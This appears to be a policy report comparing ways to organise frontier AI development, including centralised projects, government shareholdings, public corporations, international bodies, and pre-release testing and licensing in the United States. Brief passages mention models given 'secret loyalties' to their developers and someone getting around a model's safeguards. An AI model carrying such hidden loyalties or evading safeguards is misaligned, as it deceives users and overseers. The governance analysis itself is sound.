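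A single project would probably reduce racing between Western developers, but perhaps not by much, because teams inside it might still compete and regulation could also restrain separate companies. Competition can improve safety, since it gives companies reasons to look for faults in rivals' systems, publish safety research that makes them look responsible, and sell safer products if customers can tell which ones are safer.

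A single Western project could either ease or intensify the race with China. By combining the West's computing power, it might gain a larger lead, which would give it time to slow down later. But bureaucracy might hold it back, and China might merge its own projects in response. A government that created the project to beat China could also find it politically difficult to pause.

It is also uncertain whether a single project would be more secure than several. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more help from the government, but it would be a more tempting target, and attacks might begin before its defences were ready. Forethought thinks the government could protect several projects well enough, either by providing security itself or by requiring companies to meet high standards.

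Forethought's main objection is that one project would concentrate power. No rival would have both the expertise and the motive to expose its misconduct. The project would have less reason to sell its best models, so other people and companies would have weaker ones. It would also work more closely with the government, and could more easily give its models "secret loyalties", hidden biases towards the interests of their developers or a small group. Forethought fears that this could help a few people seize control of the country permanently.

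Laws could limit the project's political activity or require it to share its models. But a company in a competitive market has to sell good products to survive, whereas a monopoly would share its models only because of a policy, which the government could reverse. Forethought had seen no plan that would reliably stop a very powerful project from ignoring its own checks.

The paper tentatively concludes that centralising development would probably do more harm than good, though it calls the question very unclear. That conclusion might change if only a single project could be made secure, if regulation could not restrain Western companies, or if China proved unable to keep up. The paper also argues that how well a project is designed matters more than how many projects there are.

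### Replies from critics

In the discussion of Forethought's note, one critic compared building AGI to drawing from an urn of safe and dangerous AIs, where more projects mean more draws. The critic thought destruction was easier than defence, so one dangerous AI could do more harm than several safe ones could prevent, and a safe AI built three months earlier would offer little protection.

A defender of the note replied that one good laboratory might save the rest by finding a way to make AI safe and sharing it, or by showing through experiments that ordinary training produces dangerous models. The critic doubted that companies would give valuable secrets to competitors. The defender's reply is more convincing for warnings than for solutions, because a company loses less by publishing evidence of a danger than by giving away a method its rivals need.

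Critics also argued that having several projects makes a theft more likely, because thieves need to succeed only once. In one critic's hypothetical example, a single project has a 50 percent chance of having its models stolen. With three projects, thieves would put less effort into each, and the chance for each would fall to about 33 percent, but the chance that at least one lost its models would be 1 − 0.67³, or about 70 percent.

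Another objection was that strict regulation is itself a form of centralisation, because an official body that decides who may train which models, and how, already controls development. But a regulator that can forbid a model does not own it and cannot use it. Someone who fears that a small group will use AI to seize power therefore has good reason to prefer a regulator to a single developer.

The central disagreement is probably about whether people will keep control of AI. Forethought put the chance of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals below 10 percent. Someone who puts it much higher should worry more about the number of attempts to build it and less about which people are in charge, because a human monopoly on AI matters only while humans can control it. Even on that view, a Western merger could make things worse if it led China to race harder.

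### Comparison, correction and choice

Having several developers makes each easier to judge. INPO, the American nuclear industry's own inspectorate, could pressure a badly run plant because executives saw how much better other plants had done. With only one AI developer, a regulator would struggle to tell whether a flaw was unavoidable or the result of poor work.

A monopoly may also be slow to correct its mistakes, because nobody else is trying another approach. Competing laboratories might have published the kind of cooling tests that the US Atomic Energy Commission hid. Politicians could choose a poor leader for a single project, whereas a badly run company need not hold back its competitors.

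If there were only one developer, customers would lose their alternatives. A hospital that distrusts one developer can now buy a scan-reading system based on another's model, but it would then have to accept the sole developer's terms or do without. This may affect public acceptance of AI, since experience with biotechnology suggests that people are more willing to accept a technology when they are free to refuse it.

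Some philosophers would object even to a monopoly that behaved well. Philip Pettit argues that people are unfree if someone could interfere with them at will, whether or not anyone does. If nobody could stop a sole developer, everyone else would depend on its goodwill.

### One trainer and many sellers

Forethought describes a compromise in which a single body trains the base models, the general models that companies later adapt to particular uses. The body would do only this training and safety testing. It would have to give many private companies access to models almost as good as its best, and the companies would adapt and sell them. Many countries organise electricity in a similar way, with one company running the national grid and competing suppliers selling power to homes.

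This arrangement would end the race between Western developers to train the most capable model, but hospitals and employers could still choose between suppliers. The training body could not charge monopoly prices to the public or build a business empire on its own models.

A single accountable developer would still have a great deal of power. It would have the best models before anyone else and would probably use them in its own research. It might favour some companies when giving access, so an outside body would need to check that it treated companies equally. A government could also remove the limits on what the developer may do.

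The split would also make responsibility harder to trace. If a medical chatbot gave fatal advice, the company that adapted the model could blame the training body, which could reply that the company had removed the safeguards. The law would have to settle in advance who must test for which dangers and who pays when a test misses something.

Forethought also suggests the reverse arrangement, in which several developers train models but need a central body's approval before training a significantly more capable one. This form of licensing would not put the best models in one organisation's hands.

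### Trust after a failure

When there is only one developer, people can more easily connect its conduct with the results. It can take the credit for ten years without a serious accident, and everyone knows whom to blame if it causes one. With five developers, many people might not know which one trained the model that harmed them, and a careful company might gain little from its good record.

But a monopoly's failure would discredit the only organisation that could continue the work. If one of five developers failed, a hospital could switch to another with a better record, provided that people distinguished between the developers. Americans' reaction to Chernobyl suggests that they may not. Having several developers therefore offers some protection against a loss of trust, but perhaps not much after a severe disaster.

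A state monopoly would also tie AI more closely to whoever was in office, and people who distrusted that government would have no independent developer to turn to.

### Whether accountability needs a single developer

Several developers can each be accountable to the same outside body, as fertility clinics in the United Kingdom are to their regulator. The law can also set in advance how they share the cost of an accident, as it does for the owners of nuclear reactors in the United States.

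Having several developers can even make the threat of penalties more credible. A regulator could suspend one of five developers while customers moved to the others. Suspending the only developer might cut off hospitals, banks and government offices at once, so the regulator would hesitate.

Clear duties must also remove the pressure to race. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) modelled what that would take. Each lab in the model gains from arriving first but bears only part of the danger its speed creates. In the main example, three competing labs pass through a period of rapid progress in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. The chance is 53 percent with two labs and 81 percent with four or five.

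A shared rule that limits research at all three labs extends the period to 69 months and reduces the chance to 6 percent. Gan took the initial 75 percent from another group's scenario, so these figures illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts. When Gan starts from 25 percent instead, the rule reduces the chance to about 4 percent.

The rule sets the pace that is best for the three labs' combined interests, which is roughly the pace a single owner would choose, so in this model a merger is little safer than a binding rule. But the rule has to bind all three labs. If only one lab slows to that pace, its rivals slow much less, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 57 percent.

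The duties also have to cover the speed of development. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits. It has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI. Gan found that requiring more safety work would reduce the danger, but that labs would respond by racing faster, which would undo part of that reduction.

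Rivals may sometimes hold back without a rule requiring it. In the model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms with equal capabilities can both pause while they are only slightly ahead of what safety research can handle, but they race once they are too far ahead of it. Legal liability could also help. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that a well-designed liability rule can deter unsafe releases even when the worst outcome is extinction, because the same flaw might instead cause a smaller disaster that the developer would survive and have to pay for.

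Premise 5 is therefore too strong, because accountability requires clearly assigned duties but doesn't require that there be only one developer. The best remaining argument for a single developer is that a common rule may be hard to enforce. A lab that secretly broke the rule would improve its chance of winning, so inspectors would have to monitor every lab's computing. Companies that agreed among themselves to slow down might also break competition law, so lawmakers would probably have to impose the rule. If they could not enforce it, one developer might be safer, but only if an outside body could inspect and stop its work.

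## Governments as developers, alone or jointly

A government can own part of an AI company without taking on much of the risk of developing AI. In the United States, the main plans for public ownership in 2026 would give citizens a share of the companies' gains but leave the companies liable for any harm. Governments take on more of the risk when they train models themselves, though public models so far are much less capable than the best private ones.

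The options below run from the least government control to the most, with joint projects last because several governments would share control.

| Option | Who would decide | Who would pay if the project failed | Who would answer for harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share without votes | The company | Investors, including the state | The company |
| Share with votes or a veto | The company and the state | Investors, including the state | The company in court, and officials to voters |
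| Publicly funded model | A public laboratory | Taxpayers | Often whoever puts the model in a product |
| Public corporation | A board that the government appoints | Customers, and perhaps taxpayers | The corporation |
| Full nationalisation | The government | Taxpayers | The government, as far as the law lets people sue it |
| Joint project | The member states | Their taxpayers | Unclear, because international bodies often have legal immunity |

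### Shares without votes

The US government already owns shares in the chipmaker Intel. In August 2025, the Trump administration converted public funding for the company into a stake of nearly 10 percent, without board seats, according to *US government could take a stake in OpenAI* (Thubron, 2026). *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026) notes that by July 2026 the shares were worth about five times what the government had paid. By then the administration had made 30 such deals worth $27 billion, according to *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* (Schena, 2026).

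OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested to President Trump in early 2025 that the government take a stake in the company, according to NOTUS's *Trump’s Plan to Meet With AI Companies Was News to AI Companies*. Under a later version of the idea, described by Ziady (2026) in *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake*, each leading American AI company would give 5 percent of its shares to a fund like the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil money and pays residents a yearly dividend. OpenAI's contribution would be worth about $42.6 billion.

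Trump wanted the public to share in the success of AI for a reason close to the argument for a responsible developer. "They're going to like it better," he told reporters (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). Siegrist found that people accept a technology more readily when they expect to benefit from it, which gives this some support. But $42.6 billion is only about $125 per American, and a 5 percent return would pay each person about $6 a year.

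Non-voting shares would not let the government stop a dangerous release. If a model hurt someone, the company would owe damages, and the government could lose no more than the value of its shares. Schena, who has studied such funds for nearly 20 years, points out that owning shares would not by itself make AI companies pay for the jobs and businesses they disrupt.

The companies might gain more from the arrangement than the public would. Nolan (2026) argued in *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI* that OpenAI could win considerable political goodwill at little cost by donating shares before it sells any to the public.

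### Shares with votes or a veto

A government can have a veto over a company while owning almost none of it. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in 2025, the US government received a "golden share", which lets the president block certain decisions, such as moving jobs abroad. A golden share in an AI developer could let an official block a model's release. The public would receive none of the profits, but voters would know whom to blame if the official failed to block a dangerous model.

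Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont wants the public to have both votes and profits. He introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* on 18 June 2026. The bill would work as follows:

1. It would cover companies that receive more than $200 million a year from AI data centers, AI computing equipment, advanced robotics, or AI models trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations.
2. A company with other kinds of business would have to split off its AI business within 90 days.
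3. The AI company would pay a tax in newly issued shares, so that the Treasury held 50 percent of every class of its shares.
4. Whenever the company issued more shares, including to its staff, it would have to issue an equal number to the Treasury.
5. A public fund would hold the shares, and a new commission would manage the fund and cast its votes.

The tax would halve existing shareholders' stake in a company. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* gives the example of a company with 100 shares, which would have to create another 100 and give them to the Treasury. Sanders calls this a one-time tax, though the company would owe more shares each time it issued new ones.

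The president would appoint the seven commissioners from lists drawn up by congressional leaders, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four could belong to one party. Commissioners would serve five years, and the president could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. That protection may be weak, because in 2025 the Supreme Court let Trump dismiss similarly protected members of several agencies while their lawsuits continued.

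The commission would have to use its votes to promote workers' welfare, public safety, fair competition, the environment and the fund's solvency. It would also choose directors for each company's board. Those directors could put these goals ahead of profit, and other shareholders could not sue them for it. The commission would have to publish its votes at least every three months.

Before the bill's release, Sanders promised the government "equal representation" on each board in his article *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*. The bill goes further by requiring the commission to elect as many directors as its shares allow. In most American companies, the candidates with the most votes win, so an owner with half of the votes could often fill more than half of the seats unless nearly all the other shareholders united against it.

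Sen. Bernie Sanders's office estimated that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could pay everyone in the country more than $1,000 a year. Five percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or slightly more than $1,000 each. But the fund might not have the cash, because the bill bars payments that would require the fund to sell shares, and several of the largest AI developers lose money and pay no dividends.

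The senator's office also said that if the companies lost value, the companies would bear the losses, not the federal government. The public would have paid nothing for the shares, so it would not lose money it had spent. But the fund would bear half of any fall in value, and people who had come to rely on its payments would receive less.

### Where the two plans stand

Neither plan is close to taking effect. The Senate sent Sanders's bill to its Finance Committee on the day he introduced it. BillTrack50 lists one sponsor and no later action, and Roll Call (2026) called the bill unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends in January 2027, Sanders will have to introduce it again. He is still campaigning on the issue and recently called AI a national emergency in a Senate speech, according to The New Republic.

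The voluntary plan has no published terms. Congress might have to approve it, and not all the companies it depends on have agreed. According to NOTUS, Anthropic had not discussed the idea with the government as of June. When *Time* asked Trump about stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, 1 October 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*).

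### What Americans think of public ownership

In an experiment in Verasight's June survey, half of the sample read that "a Senator" had proposed making AI companies transfer half of their stock to a fund owned by the American public, and 69 percent of them supported the idea. The other half read the same question with Bernie Sanders named as the senator, and 64 percent of them supported it.

The five-point gap may be due to chance. The survey's margin of error was 2.8 points for all 1,690 respondents, or about 4 points for each half and 5 to 6 points for the difference between them. There is no clear evidence that Sanders's name reduced support for the proposal, and most respondents supported it with or without his name.

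The question was about who should own AI companies, and people who support public ownership don't necessarily want the government to develop AI. Under the bill, the same companies would keep training the models, and someone might support it only for the money. The question also didn't mention the votes and board seats, and it had no "not sure" option. About a third of respondents chose that option when the same survey included it in a question about who should settle safety disputes. Support for public ownership might be less firm than the 69 percent figure suggests.

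Still, the result is notable because most Americans have little confidence in the government's regulation of AI. The wording may have helped, because it described a fund belonging to "the American public" and never mentioned the government.

### Political control of AI

David Sacks, the former Trump adviser, opposed the Sanders plan because he thought it would speed up what he called "corporate-government fusion". Ma reports that Sacks warned a government could use AI to rewrite history, watch citizens and make access to services depend on approved behaviour. Sacks thought this would be much worse than political pressure on social media companies, because people will rely on AI for far more things.

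The danger depends on how much control the government has. Half of the votes and many board seats would give officials new power over what a chatbot says, but a 5 percent share without votes would not.

Supporters of public ownership can reply that governments already have power over AI companies. Ziady reports that government scrutiny held up new models from both OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, although the government owned shares in neither. Unelected private owners can also slant a model's answers. Wilkins and Tucker argue that the real question is whether the public will have any meaningful say in how a few companies change work and public debate. They add that many democracies own parts of large companies, including Volkswagen and Renault. These examples are only partly reassuring, because a government could use an AI company, unlike a carmaker, to influence what people believe.

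Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute objects on economic grounds to both government shareholdings, which he calls "soft" nationalisation, and full ownership, which he calls "hard" nationalisation. He argues that competition is how people discover which ideas work, and that a government that co-owned AI systems would have to decide which companies and technical approaches deserved support. He prefers broad taxes and regulations that apply to everyone. His argument is strong against nationalisation but weaker against a small non-voting share, which leaves those decisions to the companies.

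Even a small government stake could distort competition if officials favoured the companies in which the government held shares. American Action Forum fears that these companies would have an advantage in winning government contracts, or would use their connections to keep new competitors out. It also objects that Sanders's commission would own half of every large rival. The bill forbids the commission from coordinating the companies, but this ban would be hard to enforce when all its directors had the same goals. Weaker competition might at least slow the race to release new models.

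### When the owner is also the regulator

A government that owns shares in AI companies has a financial reason to help them grow. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) values a 2 percent stake in a $3 trillion company at $60 billion. If a new safety rule cut the company's value by a tenth, the government would lose $6 billion on paper. With Sanders's 50 percent stake, it would lose $150 billion. The US Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

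The conflict can extend beyond safety to export controls. In November 2026 Trump said he "would have loved" a government stake in Nvidia, whose chips most AI developers use. International Business Times UK pointed out that the government also decides which countries may buy those chips. As a shareholder, it would gain from sales it might otherwise forbid on security grounds.

Governments already profit from companies' success, though. The US federal tax on company profits is 21 percent, a much larger claim than a 5 percent stake, and few people think it stops the government from regulating. But the tax applies to all companies, so the government has little reason to favor one over another. It also doesn't leave the government holding shares that fall in value the day regulators announce an investigation.

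Sanders's bill deals with part of the problem by barring commissioners from owning shares in AI companies, and from working for one for five years after leaving the commission. This would stop commissioners from enriching themselves, but Congress and the president would still know that a strict safety law could shrink the payments to voters.

A state shareholder may also feel obliged to rescue a failing company. The Decoder compares this with the 2008 financial crisis, when governments bailed out banks they thought too big to fail. Fortune (2026) called a stake in companies that lose tens of billions of dollars a year is itself "a bailout in a blazer". That is unfair to a plan in which companies donate the shares, because the government would give them no money. Sanders's bill also bans bailouts from the fund, but a future Congress could still pay for one from ordinary taxes.

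### Publicly funded models

A government can also pay for its own model and leave private companies alone. Switzerland did this with Apertus, which two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released in September 2025. The larger of its two versions has 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. The developers trained it on about 15 trillion tokens (pieces of text) in more than 1,000 languages. Anyone can download it, and they also published their training methods and the tools to reconstruct the data.

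This openness addresses one cause of distrust because researchers can check how the Swiss team trained Apertus, which they cannot do with the leading companies' latest models.

Apertus was a long way from the frontier, however. A common rule of thumb estimates the computing operations needed to train a model:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

By this formula, training Apertus took about 6 × 10²⁴ operations (6 × 70 billion parameters × 15 trillion tokens). The research group Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released two months earlier, took about 5 × 10²⁶, roughly 80 times as many. Apertus would fall below the threshold for AI models in Sanders's bill.

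A public model can be useful without being the most capable. A hospital or school that distrusts the large companies could run it on its own computers. But it would do little to make frontier AI safer, because a project that is far behind gives the leading companies little reason to be more careful.

Swiss taxpayers paid for Apertus and would have lost the money if it had failed, but they took on little liability. The licence provides the model without warranty and disclaims most liability for damage, so a company that builds a medical chatbot on it may have to pay for the chatbot's mistakes. The laboratory cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded, so it must meet its duty to prevent harm almost entirely before release.

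### A public corporation

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) shows how a government could own a developer but limit ministers' control over it. Congress created the TVA in 1933 to control floods and bring electricity to a poor part of the American South. It now supplies power to about 10 million people. The president nominates its nine directors, and the Senate confirms them. The TVA pays for its power business by selling electricity and issuing bonds, which the federal government does not guarantee. A government-owned AI corporation could similarly raise money by selling access to its models.

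The TVA's history also shows that a public corporation can carry legal liability. In December 2008 a dike failed at its coal plant in Kingston, Tennessee, and more than a billion gallons of wet coal ash spilled over the surrounding land and water. The cleanup cost more than $1 billion, which the TVA recovered from its customers. A federal judge found the TVA liable in 2012, and it later paid $27.8 million to settle with property owners.

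Those residents could sue because Congress had specified in law that the TVA could "sue and be sued". In 2019 the Supreme Court confirmed that, when the TVA acts commercially, people can generally sue it as they would a private company. A law creating an AI corporation could include the same words, which would give victims a stronger claim than they would have against an ordinary government laboratory.

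A public corporation is less independent of government than it looks, though. In spring 2025 Trump dismissed two of the TVA's directors, which left the board for months with too few members to make major decisions. The BBC, the model for Chatham House's proposed British AI Corporation, has a royal charter that protects its editorial independence, but the government still negotiates its funding and renews the charter about every ten years.

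Money is the greater obstacle. Congress limits the TVA's debt to $30 billion, less than a tenth of what Anthropic alone has reportedly committed to spend on computing. A public corporation developing frontier AI would need either far more public money than the TVA has ever borrowed or customers willing to pay as much as they now pay private companies.

### Full nationalisation

Ackerman proposed full nationalisation, in which the government would own the leading developers outright. Trump firmly rejected this in his *Time* interview, though he was open to buying shares, according to TGCOM24's *IA, ora le azioni in Borsa fanno gola a Donald Trump*. Alex Karp, who runs the software company Palantir, warned other technology executives that "the momentum is on the side of people who want to nationalize", Fortune reported.

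Congress would have to agree to a government takeover of AI companies. In 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no power to do so without Congress. The Constitution also requires the government to pay fairly for property it takes. Anthropic's share offering valued it at more than $1 trillion, and investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026. Buying both would cost nearly twice what the United States spends on defence in a year. Sanders's bill would avoid this cost by classifying the transfer of shares as a tax, but courts would probably have to decide whether it is one.

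If the government developed AI itself, it would be responsible for almost everything. It would pay for failed models, decide what was safe to release, and answer to voters for the result. But people harmed by its AI might find it harder to sue the government than a company, unless Congress allowed such claims, as it did for the Tennessee Valley Authority.

The government would also be buying companies whose most valuable employees could resign. If many researchers left for private laboratories abroad, it would own companies that could no longer keep up with the leading developers, which would be beyond its control.

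### The Acheson-Lilienthal plan

Governments have seriously considered developing a dangerous technology together. In January 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and its State Department asked a committee under Dean Acheson how the world might control them. The committee relied on advisers led by David Lilienthal, chairman of the Tennessee Valley Authority, and the most influential of them was the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. Their report came out that March.

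The advisers thought a ban backed by inspections would fail. The same uranium mines and reactors could be used for either power or bombs, so inspectors would have to work out what each government intended. The report proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority own or control every dangerous stage of the work, including the mines and the plants that made bomb material. Nations could do only safer work, such as medical research, and only under licence. Any nation caught running its own dangerous plant would have broken the agreement, whatever it said the plant was for.

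The authority would spread its plants among many countries, so the arrangement would not depend on every government staying honest. If one country seized the plants on its territory, the others would have warning and plants of their own.

Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch added that violators should be sure to face punishment, and that no country should be able to veto it. The Soviet Union objected because it had few allies at the UN and relied on its veto. It also wanted the United States to destroy its bombs before any system of control began, while the Americans wanted to keep them until the system was working. In December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan went no further, and the Soviets tested a bomb in 1949.

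Baruch's additions made agreement harder, but the Soviets might have rejected the plan even without them. Stalin had ordered an urgent bomb programme in 1945 and was unlikely to let foreigners run his country's mines and reactors. For years under the plan, only the Americans would have known how to build a bomb, and the Soviets had no reason to trust them with that knowledge. A joint AI project that began with one country well ahead would face the same difficulty.

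AI would also be harder for such an authority to contain. The authority could own the largest data centers, as the Atomic Development Authority would have owned the mines. But a thief can copy a finished model, and people can run it on much less equipment than training required.

### A CERN for AI

Many proposals for joint AI development take CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, as their model. Twelve countries founded it in 1954, and about two dozen now belong to it. They contribute roughly in proportion to their national income, but each has one vote. By sharing the cost, they built a particle collider that few of them could have afforded alone.

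CERN's rules would suit AI safety research better than frontier development. Its treaty bars military work and requires it to publish its results. A laboratory studying how to test AI models could follow those rules, but one that published a model capable of helping terrorists make a pathogen would endanger the public. CERN also has little commercial competition, so its members could spend more than a decade building the collider, whereas an AI laboratory that took that long would be far out of date.

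The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels policy institute, estimated that a European version would need €30 billion to €35 billion in its first three years. That is a lot for a research laboratory, but a small fraction of what the largest technology companies spend on AI and data centers in a year.

In February 2025 the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, announced a €20 billion fund for large AI computing centres and called the scheme "akin to a CERN for AI". The centres would give companies and researchers computing power to train their own models, so the European Union would pay for AI development without developing models itself.

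### Forethought's international project

In January 2026, Forethought published philosopher William MacAskill's design for an international AGI project, which he modeled on Intelsat. The United States and ten other countries founded Intelsat in 1964 to build a worldwide system of communications satellites. Each member's voting power depended on how much it invested. This gave the United States a majority at first, but it still needed some support from other members for important decisions.

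The United States would also lead MacAskill's project, with other democracies as partners, and the project would share its benefits widely with countries outside it. Intelsat's example suggests that the United States might agree because it would not have to give up its lead or accept one vote among many. MacAskill argued that this made the design more feasible than other international projects, and that it would carry less risk of catastrophe than a project run by the United States alone. Partners could object if an American president tried to misuse the project.

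The same feature limits the protection the partners would provide. If the United States had most of the votes and the computers were on its territory, a president determined to take over the project might ignore them. China would also be outside, as the Soviet Union was in 1946, and might speed up its own work in response.

The public might trust a joint project more than one run by a single government, since partnerships were more popular than any single government among people in the RAND survey who chose an arrangement. But if the project caused a disaster, voters would find it harder to hold anyone responsible, because each member government could blame the others and no electorate could remove them all. International organisations also usually have immunity from national courts, so the founding treaty would need to specify who would compensate victims.

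### Which options move the risk

Government ownership changes little in the earlier example of a developer with $50 billion in assets that causes $500 billion of harm. A government that owned 5 percent of the developer would lose $2.5 billion when the company went bankrupt, and one that owned 50 percent would lose $25 billion. In both cases victims would go without the other $450 billion unless a law made someone else pay it.

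OpenAI's offer would therefore give the public profits but very little of the risk. Sanders's bill would give the public half of the profits and half of the shareholders' losses. It would also make the commission partly answerable for safety, because its directors could argue against a dangerous release and might be able to stop it. Apertus moved the cost of failure to taxpayers but left much of the liability with the model's users.

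A public corporation like the TVA, or a nationalised company, would shift the most responsibility to the state. The state would have the duty to prevent harm, and voters could punish a government that neglected it. But whether victims received their money would still depend on the law that created the developer. The most useful clause in such a law might let people sue the developer and commit the government to pay whatever the developer cannot. Sanders's bill contains no such commitment, which a government could make without owning any shares.

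## Companies as developers under outside duties

Companies still build nearly all frontier AI, and could keep doing so while answering to outsiders who can test, license or block their models. In June 2026 the US government took a company's best AI models off the market overnight without owning any of its shares. Such duties would place much of the development risk on the company, but people would have to trust whoever enforced them. In the United States, the officials who review models have kept their standards secret.

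### The tools and who can enforce them

| Tool | What the company must do | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitment | Keep its promise | Nobody directly, though staff, customers and investors can object |
| Independent testing | Let outsiders examine a model before release | A regulator if the law requires testing, and otherwise nobody |
| Licensing | Get official permission before training or releasing certain models | A regulator, backed by the courts |
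| Power to block | Withhold or withdraw a model when ordered to | An official with legal authority, whom a court can overrule |

When officials are slow, licensing delays the release of new models, while a power to block leaves dangerous models on sale for longer. Testing can inform either decision, but it protects people only if the developer or an official acts on the results.

### The White House accord

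The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is a voluntary commitment by Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists four layers of control that each company should have:

1. Internal controls monitor what its models can do and how they behave, in training and in use.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
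3. An outside auditor checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

President Trump called the accord "morally binding". But it has no penalties and doesn't specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement*. A company could therefore hire a lenient auditor and still keep its promise. Companies choose their financial auditors too, but the law sets standards for those audits, and an official body inspects the auditors of listed companies. The accord's text leaves open the possibility of making its four layers law.

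### Government testing before release

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a civilian unit of the Commerce Department, tests AI models before their release. On 5 May 2026 the department announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would give it early access to their models (Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026)). Within a week the announcement had disappeared from the department's website (Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026)). In June, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments, though it continued to test models, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

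By then Trump had given the leading role to security agencies. His executive order of 2 June, printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), set up the following process:

1. The government measures a model's hacking ability with a classified test.
2. The director of the National Security Agency decides whether the model is capable enough for the order to cover it.
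3. The developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it shares the model with other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to help protect critical infrastructure such as power grids.

The whole process is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

It also leaves out some dangers. The test measures hacking ability, so a model that is poor at hacking but good at designing pathogens might escape review. Theo Bearman of IAPS, an AI policy institute, pointed out that companies use their most capable models internally long before they release them, and never release some of them. A review tied to release can miss harm that happens inside the laboratory.

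### The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter that it needed an export licence before any foreign national could use its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The requirement applied even inside the United States and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, the company disabled both models for everyone.

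Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the danger. The company understood that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards. It said the demonstration it reviewed revealed only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. It argued that applying the same standard to every company would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

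Anthropic was defending its own product, and the government never published its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell whether the order was justified. Officials may have good reason to act before they can prove a danger, since a model that helps hackers can do a lot of harm in a few weeks. Anthropic supports a government power to block unsafe models, but wants a law to set out a fair and transparent process for using it.

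The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Anthropic had added safeguards and promised the government access to future models before release, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models*.

### Why critics call it licensing

In *The Many Open Questions*, a Lawfare article, Conner (2026) called the result a "de facto" licensing system. Conner had explained in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that no single step amounted to licensing, but that the order against Anthropic gave other developers reason to treat a request as a command. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to. It released the model more widely after the administration gave its approval in July. Commerce Secretary Howard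 Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable (Gokkoyun (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*).

Conner works at a left-leaning policy institute, but critics elsewhere agreed. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, had predicted when Trump signed the order that it would lead to compulsory approval.

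The description fits the system's effects better than its legal form. OpenAI did not break the law by planning a wider launch, and a writer for Just Security argued that courts would quickly stop a permit scheme that Congress had not authorised. But courts can rule only if someone sues, and a developer may lose more by fighting the government than by waiting two weeks.

Ordinary licensing also gives applicants some protection. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepted that governments may reasonably review powerful models before release, but distinguished mere discretion from a governance process, which has published thresholds, time limits and accountability. Under discretion, how a company is treated may depend on its relations with officials, and Anthropic was already suing the Pentagon when the Commerce Department's letter arrived.

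### What the public can see

The public cannot read the framework that officials finished at the end of July, which sets out how reviews of AI models work. People can read Trump's order and whatever the companies choose to announce, such as the statement by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company had submitted its Astra model for review. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or disclose who took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

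The non-profit Protect Democracy sued for the framework and related records. On 30 October officials replied that they had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and would withhold them all (Bot Mutiny, *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records*, 2026). The framework is seven pages long. Forlini (2026) reported in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that only selected companies know its details, which puts smaller developers at a disadvantage.

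Some secrecy is reasonable, because a published hacking test could show attackers what to try. But officials could keep the test secret and still publish the level of ability that triggers a review. De Mooy notes that American export rules have long worked this way. They stated which strengths of encryption needed a licence, while the government kept its assessment methods classified.

Without such rules, nobody outside can check for favouritism. Conner imagined the government secretly approving one political party as a "trusted partner" and refusing the other, so that only one party had the best models before an election. There is no evidence that this has happened, but the public would now have little chance of finding out if it did.

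### The European Union's rules

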